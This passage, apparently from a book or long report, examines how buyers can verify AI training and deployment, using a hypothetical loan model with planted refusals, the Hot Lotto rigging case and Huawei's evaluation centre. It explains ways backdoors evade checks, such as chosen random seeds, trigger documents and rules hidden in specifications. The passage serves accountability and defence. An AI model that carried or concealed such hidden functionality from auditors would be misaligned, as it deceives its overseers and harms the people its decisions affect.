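The contractor may refuse to let anyone repeat its training because its data and methods are trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would let it convince the bank that it had done a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers. The contractor first publishes a commitment to its data and starting weights, which keeps them hidden but prevents the contractor from changing them later. After each training step, the contractor produces a proof that it applied the agreed program to the committed data. The bank can check each proof in seconds or less, but producing one takes the contractor far more work.

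*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares how much computation existing systems require. The most demanding ones prove each step of fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new task. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider proofs of a large model's full training too computationally demanding to be practical, so they prove only how the model performs on a test. The trainer seals the finished model, an auditor then chooses test inputs, and the trainer proves how the sealed model scored on them. This stops the trainer from swapping or adjusting the model after seeing the test. But it doesn't show how the model was trained, and the auditor will still miss a backdoor if none of the inputs contains its trigger.

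| Method | Largest model tried | Cost | What the buyer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic log with 1% of steps rerun (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion parameters | Up to 1.19 times the usual training time | The logging program, and luck if few steps were altered |
| Training that anyone can rerun exactly (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.6 billion | About 5 times the usual training time, plus the reruns | The library, and the volunteers who check the steps |
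| Proof of every fine-tuning step (surveyed by Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes a step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself | The cryptography and the starting model |
| Proof of a score on an auditor's inputs (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations they measured | The auditor's choice of inputs |

At four minutes a step, proving 1,000 steps of fine-tuning would take about 67 hours. That delay would be inconvenient, but a company could accept it for an important model. Training a large model from scratch takes far more computation. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, whom Liu and Sharma cite, argued in June 2026 that zero-knowledge verification is possible even for training the most advanced models.

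Proving that a given model produced a given answer has become much faster. Xia and colleagues report that one system took nearly 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. They also list a newer system, from the company Attestable, that handles 53 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on a model more than twice as large.

The bank's classifier would be easier still. Liu and Sharma consider an earlier method too slow for large models, but it proves each update to a network of 10 million parameters in under a second. If the classifier is no bigger than that and needs 10,000 updates, proving all of them would take less than three hours.

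### Who supplies the random numbers

A proof that the contractor followed the agreed program on the agreed data can still leave room for a backdoor. Training usually starts from random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for some simple networks a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor by choosing those numbers carefully and doing everything else honestly. They suggest three ways to prevent this:

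- The buyer supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that it drew them properly.
- Several parties generate them together, and at least one of those parties is honest.

The last option works even if the bank and the contractor distrust each other. Suppose they need a random number from 0 to 99. Each picks a number and seals it in a commitment, then both open them. If the bank picked 62 and the contractor picked 71, they add the two to get 133 and keep the last two digits, 33. As long as the bank chose at random, the result is random, because the contractor had to choose before it saw the bank's number. The contractor could refuse to open its commitment if it disliked the total, so the bank should treat a refusal as a failed check.

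The parties must also agree not to restart training with new random numbers. Otherwise, a contractor could train 1,000 models, each from a properly generated set of random numbers, and deliver the one that happens to refuse the most people from the housing estate.

With these precautions, a proof of training can rule out backdoors that depend on tampering with the random numbers, even if no inspection of the finished model would find them.

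### Which model is running

Even a perfect proof of how the contractor made one model doesn't show that the bank is using that model. If the bank runs it on its own computers, it can compute the file's hash and compare it with the hash of the model that an auditor examined. But if the contractor runs the model and the bank only sends it applications, the bank never sees the file. Attestation deals with this as follows:

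1. The contractor loads the model into a protected part of a processor, which is meant to keep even the computer's owner from tampering with it.
2. The processor computes a hash of what it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer put there.
3. The bank checks the signature and compares the hash with the auditor's.

This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the bank has to trust the manufacturer and the protected area's design. An attacker who extracts the key could sign anything. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying training, calls attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary" because AI software in protected hardware can still be attacked through the processor or the machine around it. Thompson's warning about the lowest levels of a computer applies here too.

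The hash also has to cover everything that can affect a decision, including a chatbot's system prompt. If it covers only the weights, the contractor could leave the model unchanged and add a short program that approves certain customers before their applications reach the model. If the contractor updates the model, the hash changes, and the auditor has to examine the new version before a match can show that the running system was audited.

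### Proving one refusal

A customer usually wants to know about her own case more than about the model in general. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose that an organisation commit to its decision rule in advance and later prove that it applied that rule. They work through the American visa lottery, but the method would also suit the nurse's loan. The bank would make three commitments:

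| | What the bank seals | When | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The loan model | 1 March, before she applies | A court or regulator |
| B | Her application for 20,000 dollars | 10 March | The nurse |
| C | The decision to refuse | 10 March | The nurse |

The bank publishes A somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper. When it refuses her, it gives her the keys to B and C, so she can check that B contains the income and address she gave and that C matches her letter. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the model in A, applied to the application in B, gives the decision in C. She and her neighbours can check this proof, which reveals neither the model nor her income.

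Each commitment includes a random key as well as the sealed content. If it included only the content, anyone could hash "approve" and "refuse" and see which result matched C.

The nurse now knows that no clerk overruled the model because he disliked her, and that the bank didn't change the model after reading her application. If the bank uses the same A for everybody, she also knows that her neighbours faced the same rule. If she sues, a court can order the bank to open A and confirm that it is the model from 1 March. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the authorities could punish an organisation that can't or won't open a commitment, and assume the worst about the commitment's contents.

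They call this property procedural regularity and stress that it doesn't make the rule a good one. If the model in A contains the planted refusals, the proof is still valid, because the bank did apply that model to her application. She has lost 2,000 dollars, and the proof shows only that the bank followed its rule. The proof would be just as valid for a customer who bought the contractor's "profile-cleaning" service and asked for 20,013 dollars.

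Kroll and colleagues also discuss proving that a rule ignores a factor such as an applicant's race. But a model that never sees race can still treat people differently because of where they live. Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, since its causes often lie in society and not in the code. Deliberately planted behavior raises a similar difficulty, because a proof can cover only the properties someone thought to ask about.

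### A plant in the specification

The specification describes what the trainer is supposed to do, including the data, program and settings to use. A dishonest developer that writes the specification can hide the plant in it. Suppose the contractor's directors, who have made their deal with the high-interest lender, add this rule for cleaning the data: "Leave out repaid loans from districts where more than 5 per cent of records lack a phone number." The rule looks routine, but the estate is the only district it affects. The model learns from the estate's defaults and none of its repayments, so it refuses nearly everyone there.

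Every check in this section would then succeed. The bank's signature on the records is genuine, the log is complete, a rerun gives the same weights, and the contractor can prove that it followed the specification. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that verified training handles the case where a provider supplies only computing power, but that the case where it also supplies expertise is "considerably harder". The bank faces the harder case because it hired the contractor to decide how to build the model.

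Forcing the plant into the specification still helps, because people can read a cleaning rule but not a model's weights. If the bank can repeat the training exactly, it can also test the rule about phone numbers by removing it, keeping everything else the same and training the model again. If the share of refusals on the estate falls from 90 per cent to 10, the rule probably caused them. The bank should repeat the comparison with several sets of random numbers in case the change was a fluke. The directors would then have to explain a rule they had signed, though the result wouldn't prove that they meant any harm.

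This works less well for large language models, because their specifications include more data than anyone could read. OPEN-1B learned from 400 billion tokens, which would take about 1,900 years to read at 400 a minute without stopping. An auditor can be certain which documents went into the model and still not know that 250 of them contain a trigger, so Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they write that their method lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

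The bank's specification might be twenty pages and a table of loans, so someone could review all of it. If nobody at the bank knows enough to question the rule about phone numbers, the bank could pay a second firm to do so, preferably one the contractor didn't recommend.

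## What audits and disclosure do to responsibility

Suppose the second firm reads the specification, tests the model and reports that it found nothing wrong, but the refusals turn out to have been planted. The bank will say it relied on the firm, which will say it checked what the bank paid it to check. American lotteries faced a similar dispute after an insider rigged software that outsiders had certified.

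### The Hot Lotto fraud

Hot Lotto was a game that 16 American states ran together. Players chose five numbers from 1 to 47 and one from 1 to 19, so a ticket had about one chance in 29 million of winning the jackpot. A computer at the Multi-State Lottery Association, a non-profit body that the state lotteries own, drew the winning numbers. Eddie Tipton was the association's information security director, and The Gazette reported that his job included writing the software that drew the numbers.

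In December 2010 Tipton bought the ticket that won a $16.5 million jackpot. His associates tried to claim the prize through a trust, but the Iowa Lottery refused to pay because the trust's lawyers wouldn't reveal who had bought the ticket. In October 2014 investigators released the shop's security video, and colleagues recognised him.

Someone had wiped the older machines in Iowa by then, but Wisconsin's lottery had kept three that the association built. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), a consultant named Herb Delahanty found an altered file on them that replaced the random numbers with predictable ones when three conditions held:

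- It was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year (27 May, 23 November or 29 December, except in leap years).
- It was after 8 p.m.
- It was a Wednesday or a Saturday.

The file then calculated the numbers from facts Tipton knew, such as the machine's name and the range of numbers in the game. Delahanty found four past draws of Wisconsin's Megabucks game that met the conditions. He recreated them on the original machines and got the same winning numbers each time. A fair generator would repeat a given Megabucks draw about once in 14 million attempts.

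The association normally sent its code to outsiders to verify before a lottery used a new machine. Delahanty compared the altered file with the corresponding file in the code that would have gone to them and found that they differed. The certificate may therefore have been accurate about the code the certifier saw.

The records differ on how Tipton made the switch. According to an investigator's affidavit described in NBC Chicago's *Lottery Insider's Brother Arrested in Jackpot-Fixing Scandal*, he made it after a lottery security firm had reviewed and verified the machine. Robert Rhodes, a friend who had claimed one of the Wisconsin jackpots, told investigators he had heard a different story from Tipton. In this version, Tipton compiled the software on camera while an outside auditor watched online, and slipped in a file with the same size and checksum as the real one. A checksum is a short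 number computed from a file to catch copying errors, and a skilled programmer can often make a different file produce the same number if the checksum is a simple one. Rhodes was talking under an agreement with prosecutors, so his account calls for some caution.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2016) pointed out in *Hacking Lottery Machines* that the numbers became predictable only after the audit. Testing the finished machine would probably not have helped much either, because it worked properly on 362 days of the year, and a rigged draw looked like any other six numbers unless someone ran the draw twice under the same conditions.

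### Who paid

A jury convicted Tipton of tampering in 2015, but in June 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court dismissed that charge because prosecutors had brought it too late. According to Midpage's (2017) summary of the ruling, he had finished tampering by November 2010, the state charged him in January 2015, and it hadn't investigated diligently enough to qualify for an extension. The court also ordered a retrial on the charge of trying to redeem the ticket. The same month, Tipton admitted rigging draws in several states, and a judge later sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison and ordered him to pay $2.2 million in restitution. If someone hides something in a system well, the time limit for prosecution may expire before anyone finds it, so lawmakers might reasonably start the time limit at discovery.

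Kansas sued Eddie Tipton separately. In *Order of Summary Judgment as to Defendant Eddie Raymond Tipton* (2018), a state court applied a law against false claims and held him liable for $125,422.80, three times what the Kansas Lottery had lost on two tickets, plus $22,000 in penalties.

Players sued the association in an Iowa district court. Dale Culler's *Class Action Petition at Law and Jury Demand* (2017) argued that the association had been negligent and was vicariously liable for what Tipton did. The vicarious liability claim was stronger than the one that failed against Morrisons, because Tipton, like the bribed engineer, did the harm through work his employer had given him. The association settled for $4.3 million, which went to refund people who had bought tickets for tainted draws.

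Larry Dawson, who won the next Hot Lotto jackpot, $9 million, sued the association and the Iowa Lottery, arguing that the $16.5 million should have rolled over to him. According to The Daily Freeman-Journal's *'Lucky' Larry Dawson will get his day in court* (2019), the association replied that an honest draw might have produced another winner before him. That was a fair point, but Tipton's fraud had made it impossible to know what an honest draw would have produced.

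Iowa judges twice refused to treat the defendants as immune, first in a ruling reported by the Associated Press (2016) and again in 2019. The association then settled shortly before the trial. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the terms were confidential, but GGB News' *Multi-State Lottery Offers $1.5M Settlement* put the sum at $1.5 million. Neither case reached a verdict on whether the association had been careless, and because neither plaintiff sued the certifier, the courts did not decide whether it owed the players anything.

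### What a clean audit changes

A clean audit can show that the bank took reasonable care, but only in the areas the auditor examined. If the auditor tested the model's accuracy and never saw the training data, her report doesn't explain why the bank failed to compare the refusals with its own repayment records. The report also goes out of date, so a manager who receives a warning letter from a former employee of the contractor can't answer it with last year's audit.

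Care on the bank's part affects blame and negligence, but it doesn't repay the nurse her 2,000 dollars or correct her records.

The same report protects the contractor less, because the contractor decides who can change the model after the auditor leaves. CBS 58's *Wisconsin Lottery Investigating December 2007 Megabucks Lottery Draw* describes drawing machines that have no network connection and sit in a sealed case in a locked room, with an accountant witnessing every draw. But a lottery official told investigators that Tipton would sometimes have had remote access to the earlier machines to maintain them. Guards and witnesses could do little to stop tampering by someone the lottery had authorized to service the software.

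An audit never excuses the person who hid something in the system. Tipton needed the certificate because the lotteries expected verified machines, so getting past the certifier was part of the fraud. Someone who deceives an auditor has wronged one more person, and his effort to do so is further evidence of his intent.

The auditor takes on her own duties to do the agreed work competently, report anything suspicious and state what she didn't examine. How suspicious she has to be is an old question in accountancy. In the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896, a manager had overstated the company's inventory for years, and the auditors had copied the figures from his certificates. The English Court of Appeal held that they weren't negligent, because nothing had made them suspicious, and one judge called an auditor a watchdog and not a bloodhound. Courts have expected more of accountants since then.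 The old standard is especially unsuited to a search for hidden functionality, since the bank hires the auditor because it can't rely on the contractor's word.

A bank that hires the auditor can sue her for breach of contract. If the contractor hired her, the bank's case depends more on what she knew. In Caparo v Dickman (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to an investor who had relied on its accounts in a takeover. English courts generally ask whether the auditor knew who would rely on her report and for what purpose. The bank would have a good case if she knew the contractor would use the report to sell it the model. The nurse's case would be poor, because the auditor had no dealings with the nurse and couldn't have known how many people were in the same position.

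Contracts often cap an auditor's liability, which affects how hard she looks. Suppose $40,000 of extra work would raise her chance of catching a hidden behaviour from 50 to 70 per cent, 1 model in 100 contains one, and she is liable for any she misses. If her liability is capped at her fee of $200,000, the extra work saves her an average of 0.01 × 0.2 × $200,000, or $400. If she had to cover a loss of $50 million, it would save her $100,000. Few firms would accept liability that large without insurance, so a sensible cap would fall between the two.

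Nobody should hold an auditor responsible for missing a backdoor that no feasible inspection could find. But if she reported that the model contained no backdoors, she claimed more than she could know, and she should be held responsible for that claim even if her tests were faultless.

### When an audit becomes a shield

A company that wants protection more than information can order a narrow audit and quote the result widely. Suppose experts checked only the model's accuracy, and the bank answers the nurse's complaint with "independent experts approved the model". The bank is then using the experts much as the department chair used her packed committee.

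The auditor's independence is one safeguard. Ontario's gaming regulator, the AGCO, forbids cheat code in gaming machines, and its *Gaming Device Control Programs* requires someone not directly involved in developing the machine to certify the review of its source code. The regulator can also order a new review after changes. A rule like this would have caught Tipton's file only if the reviewers had compared the code they read with the code on the machines.

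An auditor's independence also depends on who can hire and dismiss her. A contractor that hires its own auditor can replace her with someone less thorough next year, so the bank would do better to choose the auditor itself and bill the contractor.

She also needs access to the training data and records as well as the model, and her report should state its scope, including anything she asked for and didn't get. She should also publish her detection rate. The bank could help measure it by sending her twenty unlabelled models, ten with known plants and ten clean. A report that she found six of the ten plants and wrongly flagged one clean model would be much more useful than a certificate.

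### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Few buyers have examined a supplier as closely as Britain examined Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to look for risks in products used in British networks. The centre had 39 staff and produced 30 reports in 2020, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. Huawei owned the centre through a subsidiary, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and Huawei gave them its source code.

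The oversight board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) told the government's National Security Adviser that the centre had provided assurance that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* (2018) offered "only limited assurance". The Register's *UK's Huawei handler dials back support for Chinese giant's kit* (2018) attributed the change to shortcomings in Huawei's engineering that had exposed new risks. The board gave limited assurance again in 2019 and 2020, and in 2021 it found no overall improvement in quality.

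As well as having the source code, the centre had to know that the code matched the equipment in use. Engineers call this match binary equivalence, and it was missing in Tipton's case. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei supplied code that evaluators could easily link to the deployed product for eight product builds. It promised to do the same for every new official release sold to British carriers from that December.

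Poor engineering also makes a deliberately planted flaw harder to recognise. In 2019 the centre found critical weaknesses caused by badly written code. Li and Soo, in *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws*, reported that the board had ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of that year's defects. The finding cleared Huawei of a serious accusation but didn't make its equipment any safer for network operators.

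The accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited the centre every year to check whether it was free from Huawei's influence. The audits expressly excluded the quality of the technical testing, so their findings were not approval of the equipment. In 2020, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*, Ernst & Young had no major concern about the centre's independence, but the board still gave only limited assurance about the equipment.

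The centre also depended on others for access. Huawei was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre requested in 2020, although the board found that this did no harm. The board was more worried about a contractual matter that had in practice restricted which products the government could choose to examine.

In July 2020 the government's cyber security agency advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products, because new American sanctions would make them harder to assess. The centre had still done its work well, because after 2018 no operator or minister could say that experts had cleared the equipment. Anyone who kept using it was knowingly accepting a risk. An honest auditor leaves the decision to accept a risk, and the responsibility for it, with the people who have to make it.

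The bank has even less to go on, since its auditor can't read a model's weights as Huawei's evaluators read source code.

### Audits and whistleblowers in American law

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the annual audits become compulsory on 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says they apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. The law also sets rules on the auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

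Auditors will check whether a developer complies with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is mainly about catastrophic risks, defined by harms such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A developer could pass the audit even if its model were secretly loyal to someone, unless the developer's own safety framework covers secret loyalties. The law doesn't cover the bank's contractor, because the company is too small and a model that refuses loans doesn't pose a catastrophic risk.

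Employees can reveal things that no auditor would find. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Similar protections start in Illinois on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) and include confidential reporting channels (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An engineer who exposed a rigged loan model in California would have to rely instead on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report crimes of any kind.

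Suppose five people at the contractor know of the directors' order. If fear leaves each of them with a 2 per cent chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one speaks up rises to about 41 per cent. Protection does not help expose an engineer who works alone, and it helps little when everyone who knows shares in the profits. Rhodes told investigators about his friend Tipton only in December 2015, after a jury had convicted Tipton.

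### Ideological judgements in government models

An executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, comes closer to addressing hidden functionality in the sense used here. It applies to language models that federal agencies buy, and prohibits developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or they are "readily accessible to the end user". The second exception makes concealment part of the violation. People are likely to disagree about what counts as an ideological judgement.

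The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December, tells agencies how to apply the order. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance lapses after two years unless the office extends it. It doesn't bind national security systems. Agencies must request at least these from a vendor:

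- its policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data, known as a card
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the rules.

An agency can also ask about system prompts, filters, tests for bias and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's regulations. The last question would be useful for a model like DeepSeek-R1. But the guidance advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as weights, and most of the evidence comes from the vendor. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance in *Lawfare* for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

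A vendor that has hidden a bias will not mention it on the card. Asking is still worthwhile, because a vendor that answers falsely has lied rather than just stayed silent, and an agency can prove the lie later. The guidance also directs agencies to make these requirements material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A vendor that lied about a material requirement might also face triple damages under the federal False Claims Act, as Tipton did under the Kansas one.

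### Refusing it, pricing it or missing it

A buyer who knows about a function can refuse it or ask for a lower price, and a developer who hides the function takes away that choice. Suppose the bank would save $100,000 a year by using the model but lose $30,000 a year in business because of a built-in rule against small loans. If the contractor discloses the rule, the bank will pay no more than $70,000 a year or will ask the contractor to remove it. If the contractor hides the rule, the bank might pay $95,000 and lose $25,000 a year without knowing why.

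Disclosure also shifts some responsibility to the bank. Once the bank knows about a function and uses the model anyway, it can't claim it was deceived, and it shares the blame for what the function does to other people. If the contractor admitted that the model refused reliable customers from the housing estate, a decent bank would reject the model. A bank that accepted it would knowingly wrong the nurse, and it couldn't consent on her behalf.

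Much depends on whether anyone is likely to notice the disclosure. Illinois lets developers put required information in a larger document such as a system card, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This is convenient and usually harmless, but suppose page 212 of the contractor's 300-page manual reads "area-level adjustments may apply where contact data is incomplete". The contractor can say it disclosed the refusals, even though hardly anyone reading that sentence would realize that the model turns down a whole estate.

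Under English contract law, a party that wants to enforce an unusually onerous term must have done enough to draw attention to it. In Interfoto v Stiletto (1989), an advertising agency borrowed 47 photographic transparencies from a library and returned them late. The library billed it £3,783.50, based on a charge in the delivery note of £5 a day for each transparency. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the charge because the library hadn't made it prominent enough. The case concerned a price and not the workings of a product, but the same principle suits hidden functionality. The more surprising and harmful a function is, the more plainly the developer should point it out.

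A contractor that writes a vague sentence hoping nobody will understand it is still concealing the function. The bank may deserve some blame for not reading the manual, especially if it paid a firm to do so, but its carelessness doesn't excuse the contractor's dishonesty. The nurse never sees the manual, but if her refusal letter said that her district had counted against her, she would at least know what to challenge.
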